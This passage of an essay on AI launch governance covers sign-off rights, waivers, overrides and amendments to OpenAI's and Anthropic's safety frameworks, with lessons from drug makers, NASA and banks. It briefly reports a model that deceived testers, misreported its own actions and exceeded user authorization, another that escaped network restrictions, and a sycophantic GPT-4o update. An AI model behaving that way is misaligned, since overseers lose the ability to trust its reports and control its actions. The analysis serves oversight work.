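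Rosenbacke and colleagues want whoever challenges a decision to be someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it going through. A developer that pays its staff partly in shares can't fully achieve this, since a successful launch raises the value of the reviewer's shares, but it can keep launch targets out of the reviewer's bonus. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also leave challengers' names out of the public record, so that a junior employee can object safely.

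Job security is at least as important as pay. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from his post as head of Preparedness in July 2024, and his successor had left the post by the following spring. There is no evidence that either man lost the post for objecting to a launch. Still, someone who expects to need a new assignment within a year has a reason to stay on good terms with the managers who decide assignments.

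A rule for the Thursday launch could combine these choices as follows:

> No model above the threshold goes to customers until the head of evaluations, or a named deputy, approves the release in writing. The head of evaluations may refuse only if evidence about severe risk is missing or inadequate, and must give the reason within one working day. They may also delay a release once, for up to five working days, over a concern they cannot yet prove. If neither they nor the deputy replies, the release waits and the question goes to the chief executive. The product manager may appeal a refusal to the board's safety committee. The board appoints the head of evaluations and sets their pay, and only the board can remove them.

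A chief executive would probably strike out the last sentence first. Without it, the holder can still refuse sign-off, but only for as long as the chief executive tolerates the refusals.

### Staff with duties and no authority

Technology companies have long employed people to work on AI ethics without giving them the right to refuse sign-off. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations about what helped and hindered this work. Many said their employers acted mainly under outside pressure, such as bad press. Some did the work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it in performance reviews.

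Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study of staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found a gap between what companies' policies promised and what product teams did. The interviewees struggled to get attention in workplaces focused on product launches. Their companies rewarded measurable results, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. The interviewees relied mostly on persuasion, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they needed for it. People who raised a problem took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalized groups.

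Engineers may be no better placed than policy teams to get concerns resolved. In *It's about Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't get their concerns resolved, because they feared for their jobs or because the organization had no incentive to listen. Moving a duty from the policy team to engineers therefore doesn't solve the problem if they don't also get the right to refuse sign-off.

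All three studies are small or rely on volunteers, and none compares staff who had a veto with staff who didn't, so they can't show that a veto would have helped. The fieldwork also predates most developers' safety frameworks, and it covered general software and AI work, where typical concerns were bias and privacy rather than biological weapons. No similar study of safety staff at the leading developers seems to have appeared since. The newer evidence comes from court testimony, companies' own accounts and journalism, which are more dramatic but less systematic.

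### The joint board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up

In 2023, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI that had something close to a sign-off right. The companies had to bring a model to the board before its first release or later deployment if the model reached capability thresholds they had defined. They had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them on GPT-4, among other models.

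The best-known allegation against this arrangement is that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Indian users of Bing in 2022 without the joint board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which reported that Microsoft ran the test quietly and against OpenAI's advice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar claim in Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). He said he had heard that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout once it learned of the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it.

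If these accounts are right, OpenAI was the objector, and the joint board had the right to review the model before anyone deployed it. Microsoft decided the outcome because it ran Bing. Bing's release system apparently didn't check for the board's approval, so Microsoft's engineers could deploy the model without overruling the board or even arguing with it.

*The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

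Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a comparable episode in a video deposition for the Musk trial. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. Techyes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026) reports that she then made sure the model went through the board.

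Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a more damaging account of what may be the same episode. Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom that Molo accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it didn't need one. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, they can't both be right, and her sworn account deserves more weight than an opposing lawyer's summary.

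On Murati's account, she was the objector, and no one mentioned her having a formal veto. But she was a senior executive who could insist on the review, and she made a second inquiry. A release engineer who heard from the chief executive that the lawyers had approved an exemption would be unlikely to check with them. Secondhand reports of approval can be wrong, which is also why Toner needed to see documents. Only the holder of a sign-off right should be able to record an approval or an exemption, and the release gate should check for that record.

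### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

OpenAI did review the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of the review process. Before each launch, the company ran automated tests of the model's usefulness and behaviour, safety evaluations, and trials with a small share of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks".

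Only some of OpenAI's evaluations could block a launch, and those dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception but used them more to follow progress than to stop a release, and it had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the new model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the update. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' word alone but released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

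The testers objected, but they could only advise, and the users' approval outweighed their objections. In its account, OpenAI doesn't name who made the decision. The users' approval was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably helped make the model more agreeable. Trial users who liked the result were partly confirming that this training had worked.

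A veto might not have saved the launch, because the testers worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy, which they hadn't identified as the danger. Few people would cancel a product because it felt slightly off. A short delay would have been easier to justify and given somebody time to find out what the testers had noticed.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and user trials looked good. This gives testers' doubts more weight, but it doesn't give any particular tester the power to act on them.

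### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, the company confirmed it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in internal tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also went beyond the work users had authorized without checking with them.

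Part of the safety problem came with an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the new model was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up on hard tasks, and that the company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. A product manager could have made an honest case for releasing the model because of that improvement.

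According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the objection came from researchers who flagged the behaviour during testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, but none of these reports identifies who made it. Jain may have refused to sign off, Altman may have accepted a SAG recommendation against release, or he may have decided before anyone had to ask him. Under OpenAI's published rules, the final decision belonged to Altman or his delegate, so the researchers most likely could advise against release but not block it, and had a boss who was willing to listen.

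He had good reasons to be receptive. An OpenAI model had escaped its network restrictions eight days earlier, and the company had paused training of its most capable models. It also had other models to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two other GPT-6 models the week before and promised more soon. OpenAI therefore had much less to lose by shelving a model than a company with one product and a rival about to overtake it would.

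Even so, the case is evidence that poor results on behaviour can stop a planned release, as OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode. We don't know whether that promise influenced anyone in September. In both cases where a concern prevailed, someone senior took it up, and no report mentions a formal veto. This may be how companies generally work, or it may only reflect which stories reach a courtroom or a newspaper.

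### Drug batches, shuttles and banks

Some other industries have written the right to refuse into law or into their organization charts.

| Arrangement | Who holds the right | What they can refuse | What backs the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug quality unit | A unit that the manufacturer designates | Batches, ingredients, packaging, labels and procedures | A federal rule that makes its approval a condition of release |
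| EU Qualified Person | A named individual with set qualifications | Certification of a batch | A personal legal duty |
| NASA technical authority | Engineers, safety staff and medical staff outside the project's chain of command | Departures from technical requirements in their field | Separate funding and reporting lines |
| Bank chief risk officer | A senior executive | Varies by bank | At the largest US banks, direct access to the board's risk committee |

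The American drug rule, 21 CFR 211.22, is the plainest example. Every manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" each batch and the materials that go into it. A related rule requires the unit to review a batch's production records before the company releases it. The manufacturer employs the unit and pays its staff, so the unit is less independent than an outside inspector. But the law treats a drug made in breach of these rules as adulterated even if it would harm nobody, so a plant manager who ships a batch over the unit's refusal has a legal problem. Even so, Food and Drug Administration inspectors regularly cite companies whose quality units lack written procedures or don't follow them.

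In the drug industry, rejecting a batch is routine. The unit responsible compares test results with a specification the company set long before, and nobody treats a rejection as an accusation. Model launches are rarer and vary more, and their pass marks are newer. But a developer that has set pass marks in advance, such as 299 blocked requests for each filter, has already moved some way towards the same routine.

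Under the EU's 2001 medicines directive, a manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who is personally responsible for certifying in a register that each batch meets the requirements. This person ordinarily has a university degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology and at least two years' practical experience. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting the duty. An employee under pressure to sign can therefore answer that signing would put their own career at risk, and the manager can't ask someone more willing unless that person is also qualified. AI safety has no comparable profession, so the head of evaluations in the Thursday case would have to refuse without that protection.

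NASA tried to rebuild its checks after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. Headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA later spread the role across engineering, safety and medical staff who report outside the projects they check.

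In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against the next shuttle launch because they were still worried about foam. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two men accepted his decision because the crew could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The July flight ended safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. Both men had refused openly and kept their jobs, and everyone knew the decision to launch was Griffin's.

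Banking offers some quantitative evidence, though it is weaker than one would like. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied just over 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. Their index of the strength of each bank's risk management took account of whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next, measured by the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

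Banks choose their own risk officers. A cautious board may appoint a powerful one and also avoid dangerous mortgages, in which case the officer gets credit for the board's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture, and used further statistical methods to limit the problem of reverse causation. A change of culture that altered both the index and the risk would still distort their results. The index measures standing, for which relative pay is a sensible proxy, but it does not record whether anyone could veto a trade.

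*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better returns during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. As with the other paper, the reporting line may not have caused the difference. Still, the two papers give a developer some reason to worry more about the holder's rank and reporting line than about the exact wording of the right.

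### Should policy staff hold it?

These industries gave the right to refuse sign-off to people who know the product in detail, such as the drug inspector and the NASA engineer. A policy employee like the one in the Thursday case probably can't tell whether 299 test requests resemble what an attacker would send, so an engineer could talk them out of a correct refusal, or they could insist on a foolish one despite the engineer's objections.

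Policy staff's lack of technical knowledge is a serious objection to letting them judge the quality of evidence, but a much weaker objection to letting them check that the evidence exists. Anyone can see that a launch file contains five test records when the rule requires ten. A developer could therefore let policy staff refuse a launch when a required item is missing, and let a technical reviewer refuse it when an item isn't good enough. Expertise alone is not sufficient, since the GPT-4o testers had plenty of technical knowledge but no authority to act on it.

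Managers will complain first about delay, most of which comes from applying the right too widely. If a developer ships 200 changes a year and each waits two days for a signature, the waits add up to 400 days across its teams. If only changes that touch severe risks need a signature, and there are ten of those, the total falls to 20 days. A one-day limit for replies and a faster route for urgent repairs would reduce it further.

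More worryingly, engineers may stop thinking about safety once somebody else has to sign for it. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that large American banks expanded their use of risky new derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. One of their explanations is that managers became less vigilant once an expert had the job of watching risk. This seems to conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli's findings, but both could be right if merely having a risk officer makes managers complacent, and a well-paid officer with an active committee restrains risk enough to outweigh that.

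Developers can reduce this danger by leaving responsibility with the people who build, as OpenAI's training guidelines do with the senior leader of a run. They can also give more people the right to stop work. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord on a Toyota production line, which lets any worker stop the factory and protects them from punishment for doing so. If the deployment engineer could also stop the Thursday launch, the policy employee's signature would be less tempting as an excuse. The cord works partly because most stops on a production line are brief and inexpensive. Stopping a launch that customers are waiting for takes longer and costs more, so someone the engineer believes would need to promise that nobody will be punished for it.

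The problem that would trouble a veto holder most is that, if they can only approve or refuse, refusing may feel too risky. Blocking a flagship product would make enemies of half the company, and the holder might be wrong. They may therefore save the veto for an emergency and sign everything in the meantime, until their colleagues regard the signature as a formality and a refusal becomes even more shocking. Policy staff are especially exposed because they have few allies in engineering and can't easily move to another team there.

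Kolter testified that the committee's two requests for delay met no resistance, which is somewhat reassuring. But he chairs a committee of the board, and a mid-level employee can't assume the same reception. It helps more to let the holder take smaller steps, such as asking for a delay or approving a release to a limited group. The holder can then act without refusing, and frequent small interventions make a refusal less of a scandal. Executives should also avoid scoring the holder by the number of refusals, because a target of zero rewards silence and any higher target rewards pointless obstruction.

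### Other people who could hold it

Giving the right to a technical person outside the product team answers the complaint about knowledge, and it is roughly what NASA chose. The head of evaluations would be a natural candidate. But this person trained with the engineers, socializes with them and may want a job on their team next year, so may share their optimism about a model that has behaved well so far.

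Embedded reviewers work with the launch team from the start of a project but keep their own manager. They find out about missing tests early, when the problem is still easy to fix. In the Thursday case, an embedded reviewer would have seen the date and the test schedule weeks earlier and could have pointed out that they didn't fit. Someone who spends months with a team also comes to want its launch to succeed. Rotating reviewers between teams limits that, but they lose some of the familiarity that made them useful. An embedded reviewer needs a refusal right, or at least a quick way to reach someone who has one, or they will end up like the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

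Joint approval requires signatures from both the product side and the safety side. Unlike a lone safety veto, it keeps the product manager responsible. The Soviet army's experience with two signatures suggests that the signers will blame each other when something goes wrong, so each should certify something different. The product manager could certify that the model being released is the one in the test records and that the customers are the ones the reviewers had in mind. The head of evaluations could certify that the test results support the release.

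For most developers, the best arrangement is probably joint approval, with a technical person holding the safety side's sign-off and policy staff having a narrower right to refuse an incomplete file. On Tuesday afternoon, the policy employee would open the launch file, find five test records missing and decline to pass it on, without having to argue about filters with the engineer or risk with the product manager. The head of evaluations would finish the tests by Monday and then decide whether the results were good enough. The product manager would still have to call customers about the delay, and could fairly ask why nobody had checked for missing records two weeks earlier.

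## Handling exceptions, overrides and changes to the rules

Before calling customers about a delay, the product manager in the Thursday case can look for a way to launch without breaking the rule. They can request a waiver for the five missing test records or ask the chief executive to override the refusal. They can argue that the model is only an update and that the rule doesn't cover updates. With more time, they could get the company to rewrite the rule. All of these can be legitimate, and someone would soon have to break a framework that allowed none of them. But they can also let the company release a model that hasn't been fully tested and still truthfully report that it followed its policy.

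| Route | What happens to the rule | Who should hold the power | What record it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | It stands, with an exception for one launch | A technical reviewer outside the launch team | A dated permission with limits and an expiry |
| Override | It stands, but a superior proceeds against a refusal | The chief executive | The refusal and the reasons for rejecting it, sent to the board before launch |
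| Interpretation | The words stay the same but may cover less | An officer with no launch targets | A written ruling that colleagues can look up |
| Amendment | The words change | The board | Old and new text side by side, with a reason and a start date |

The chief executive should grant waivers only when the usual approver and the deputy both fail to reply. A chief executive who can grant them routinely never has to overrule a colleague openly, the way NASA's administrator did in 2006, and the board sees a waiver form instead of the disagreement.

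Interpreting a rule leaves the least trace, because the person doing it may not think they are making an exception. In its review of its policy's first year, Anthropic said it had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy with tests it thought were better. It hadn't amended the policy first, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required that. The policy also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for further growth in a model. In one domain the tests weren't designed to establish that margin, and Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions, then revised the text. These readings may have been sensible, but Anthropic was interpreting a rule that constrained its own conduct, and outsiders learned of the readings only because it chose to publish them.

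A company can reduce the temptation by defining unclear terms before a launch depends on them. If the officer has already ruled that new weights always count as a new model, the product manager can't reopen the question in launch week.

### What a waiver should contain

Suppose this is the company's 21st launch under the rule. A sound waiver for it might read:

> Launch 21 may go ahead on Thursday with test records for five of its ten filters. The other tests will take until Monday because the test servers failed last week. This permission covers only the version with the recorded hash, and only 200 business customers whose identities we have checked. Until the tests finish, staff will read every biology and chemistry request before the model answers it. The permission ends at 6 p.m. on Monday, when the release program will withdraw the model unless all ten records are in. The head of evaluations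 approved this on Wednesday and sent a copy to the board's safety committee the same day.

The reason for an exception has to be something other than the deadline, since every late launch could cite one. The scope stops the team from reusing the permission for a different version or a larger group of customers. The expiry date matters most when the exception ends automatically, because then the people who want more time have to ask for it.

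The substitute safeguard has to address the same danger as the missing tests, and one that takes no effort probably doesn't replace much of them. In this case, reading the requests would help, but watching for crashes wouldn't. If each customer sends ten such requests a day and each takes three minutes to read, staff will need 100 hours a day, or about a dozen people. Given that workload, the product manager may decide to wait until Monday.

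### Nine waivers in twenty launches

The board also needs to see waivers together, because each one can look reasonable by itself. In this invented log of the company's previous 20 launches, there were two waivers in the first ten launches and seven in the next ten.

| Launch | What the waiver allowed | Substitute safeguard | Missing work done by expiry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Test records a day late | Second researcher checked the file | Yes |
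| 8 | 9 of 10 filters tested | 200 customers only | Yes |
| 11 | 9 of 10 filters tested | 200 customers only | Yes |
| 12 | 9 of 10 filters tested | 2,000 customers only | Yes |
| 14 | 8 of 10 filters tested | Extra monitoring | Late |
| 15 | No full retest after a reworded instruction | Short automated run | Yes |
| 17 | 7 of 10 filters tested | Extra monitoring | Late |
| 19 | No full retest after a reworded instruction | Short automated run | Yes |
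| 20 | 6 of 10 filters tested | Extra monitoring | No |

Chance could explain the rise, but it would rarely produce one this large. If nine waivers fell at random among 20 launches, seven or more would fall in the second half about 3.5% of the time. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time.

A more encouraging possibility is that record-keeping improved. Engineers may have skipped tests without asking during the first ten launches and later started following the proper procedure, which would make the early count too low. The company can check by comparing the release program's records with the log.

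The waivers for launches 15 and 19 suggest a different problem, which is that the rule is probably too strict in some cases. Both excused a full retest after somebody reworded an instruction, and a short automated run seems to have been enough each time. The company should amend the rule for such cases so that staff don't get used to asking for exceptions.

The six waivers for filter tests are more worrying. The number of tested filters fell from nine to six, the substitutes got weaker, and the company stopped finishing the work on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. She called it the normalization of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard.

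Rubber O-rings were meant to seal the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a ring, which the design didn't allow for. Vaughan found that the engineers and their managers repeated the same steps over the following years. When a sign of danger appeared, they formally acknowledged the added risk, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. By 1985, damage that would have alarmed them in 1981 was within their experience.

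In July 1985 the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a launch constraint on the shuttle because of O-ring damage. He then waived it for every flight through *Challenger*'s last. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had no system requiring all levels of management to consider such waivers. On the night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying in the cold, and their managers reversed the recommendation after NASA challenged it.

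Vaughan argued that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures. This point is the most relevant to a developer, because every line of the invented log could have a valid signature. But many engineers tolerate small anomalies for years, and her account, which looks back at one organization, can't show how often this kind of drift ends in disaster.

The product manager asking for launch 21 can point out that it has only one fewer tested filter than launch 20, and that nothing went wrong last time. The first comparison is with the latest exception instead of the rule, which requires ten tests. The second point is weak evidence, because if each launch with missing tests carried a 1% chance of disaster, six in a row would still pass safely about 94% of the time.

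A company could require the board to review any rule that staff have waived three times in ten launches. The directors would then have to pay for faster testing, change the rule or stop granting the waiver. In this log, the review would have come at launch 12, when nine of the ten filters still had tests.

### Anthropic's changes to its own policy

A developer that keeps having trouble with a rule can amend it. Anthropic has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023, and two of the changes drew most of the criticism.

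On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights. A footnote had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to withstand. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer had to protect against a skilled employee stealing the weights without a state's involvement. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under ASL-3.

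Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic could fairly answer that stopping a determined insider is extremely difficult and that it still introduced costly protections against other thieves. But if the old requirement was unrealistic, it had been so for months, and the best time to change it was before a launch depended on it.

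The larger change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. From 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause training or delay release whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for a model's level. The promise was nearly unconditional. Under a footnote in version 2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

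Version 3.0 made that exception the general approach. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build protections while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. The company therefore split its old commitments into plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

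Some commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic says it aims to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Both conditions leave Anthropic to judge its rivals' safeguards or progress, which the rivals have strong reasons to keep secret.

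The collective-action argument is serious, and it would be odd to demand that a company make the world more dangerous to be consistent. Its weakness is that every developer can use it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each carry on because the other two would, even if all three sincerely regret the race. The argument also assumes that a pause wouldn't influence anyone else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that responsible practices spread between companies because recruits and customers ask for them, and calls these effects "very strong". He adds that they work best for the company in the lead, so a company that falls behind by pausing loses some of its influence. The two arguments are compatible, but weighing them requires an estimate of how far a pause would set a company back and how many rivals would follow, which Anthropic hasn't published.

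Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft of version 3.0, told Time magazine that the change was understandable. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The O-ring problem that Vaughan studied fits this pattern quite well.

Later amendments are harder to classify as weaker or stronger. The February text on novel biological and chemical weapons covered AI systems that could "significantly help" a threat actor cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's July 2026 version is stricter in that it includes weapons that could cause damage comparable to that of COVID-19. But it applies only if the model can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is a harder test to meet than significant help. The February text might have covered a model that made a skilled team much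 faster without replacing such a specialist, while the July text might not.

The threshold for automating AI research became easier to meet in at least one respect. In February it depended on what a model could do. By July, Anthropic could also treat it as met if the company expected AI research to double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet it. Under the February wording, Anthropic could probably have waited to declare the threshold met.

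### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and assess that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that they are.

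The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders can check it. The comparison with the rival can allow large cuts to safeguards. If OpenAI's filters blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 40%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself. The comparison does limit a race between two companies that both follow the clause, since neither can make its safeguards weaker than the other's. A third company that doesn't follow it could still lead both to weaken theirs.

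A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Suppose the group finds a weaker set of filters sufficient because a rival's model is already available with almost none. OpenAI could call this an ordinary judgement under the framework and announce nothing, or it could decide that the three conditions apply. The framework doesn't settle which is correct, so a policy employee should get a ruling before a competitor's launch makes the question urgent.

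OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any use of the clause. On paper, the clause is narrower than Anthropic's version 3.0, because the normal requirement stays in place until a rival has released something, whereas Anthropic changed its general commitments in anticipation.

### Did the old text bind anyone?

Critics of Anthropic can argue that a promise the company drops when it becomes inconvenient never bound it. Others can argue that amending a rule suggests it had some force, because nobody bothers to amend a rule that everyone ignores. OpenAI never amended its pledge of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team, but according to Kahn's sources, it didn't deliver the chips.

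The May 2025 footnote partly supports the second argument. Someone at Anthropic evidently thought that launching Opus 4 under the old wording might violate it, or at least that people could reasonably say so. The text was therefore strong enough that staff wouldn't ignore it, but not strong enough to delay the model, since the company could change it in time. The rule constrained the people who had to follow it much more than those who could rewrite it.

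The pledge to pause is harder to judge because Anthropic removed it before it was tested. By the company's own account, the conflict it was worried about had not occurred by February 2026, so nobody found out whether it would have kept the pledge when that meant falling behind.

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* adds that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Smaller research projects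 continued.

Anthropic had said in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it used that freedom. Supporters of version 3.0 can fairly point to this as evidence that the company didn't need the old pledge to stop. But an engineer who wanted the delay to last until March would have no clause to cite. The delay depends on Amodei, who wrote the same month that pausing AI development altogether was infeasible and undesirable.

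### Who approves an amendment

A company can make its rules bind for longer by making them harder to change. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer still proposes changes under the current version. Being consulted doesn't let the trust veto a change, but its power to elect directors gives the board a reason to listen.

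At OpenAI, amendments to the Preparedness Framework go through the same process as launches, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. So the person who can override the group on one release can also amend the rule for all later ones, and the amendment may cause less controversy. Anthropic's procedure is better because the directors must approve changes beforehand. It didn't stop either of the disputed changes, but outsiders don't know what the directors asked or whether they sent earlier drafts back.

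Anthropic also keeps better public records. It publishes old versions of the policy with changes marked. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on amendments since the previous report, including the revised thresholds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has finished or meaningfully changed, so readers can compare the results with what was promised. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all participants in its public bug bounty combined, with a target date of 1 January 2027. It reported completing this on 6 October.

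The goals in this roadmap aren't hard commitments, and Anthropic can change them, but it says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. This would be a good rule for the policy itself, particularly with a waiting period. If a weaker requirement took effect only after 90 days and never applied to a model already in training, the May 2025 amendment would have come too late for Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to delay the launch or issue a waiver that named the gap, and either would have told the board and the public much more about what the company was giving up. Changes that strengthen a rule could still take effect immediately.

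### Limits that rivals would share

Companies with better amendment procedures would still face competitive pressure to amend their rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman propose standards for all leading developers. The first principle would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, though the limit could rise over time. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

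In the agency condition, shared thresholds would reduce *g*, the gain from skipping a safeguard, because a company that stopped at a threshold would lose less ground if its rivals had to stop there too. Shared thresholds would also make Anthropic's conditional commitments more definite, since "doing the same" would mean meeting a stated requirement. OpenAI had already called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* in September.

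OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)*

A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among eight tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and developers can calculate it throughout training with little compute.

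Perplexity is difficult to compare between companies. If two models give a passage the same total log probability of −250 (natural log), but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their perplexities are about 12.2 and 7.4, although neither predicted the passage better. Developers could correct for this by dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to use the same test passages, which no model had seen in training.

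According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that comparison is a problem and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore keep making its model more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and it wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

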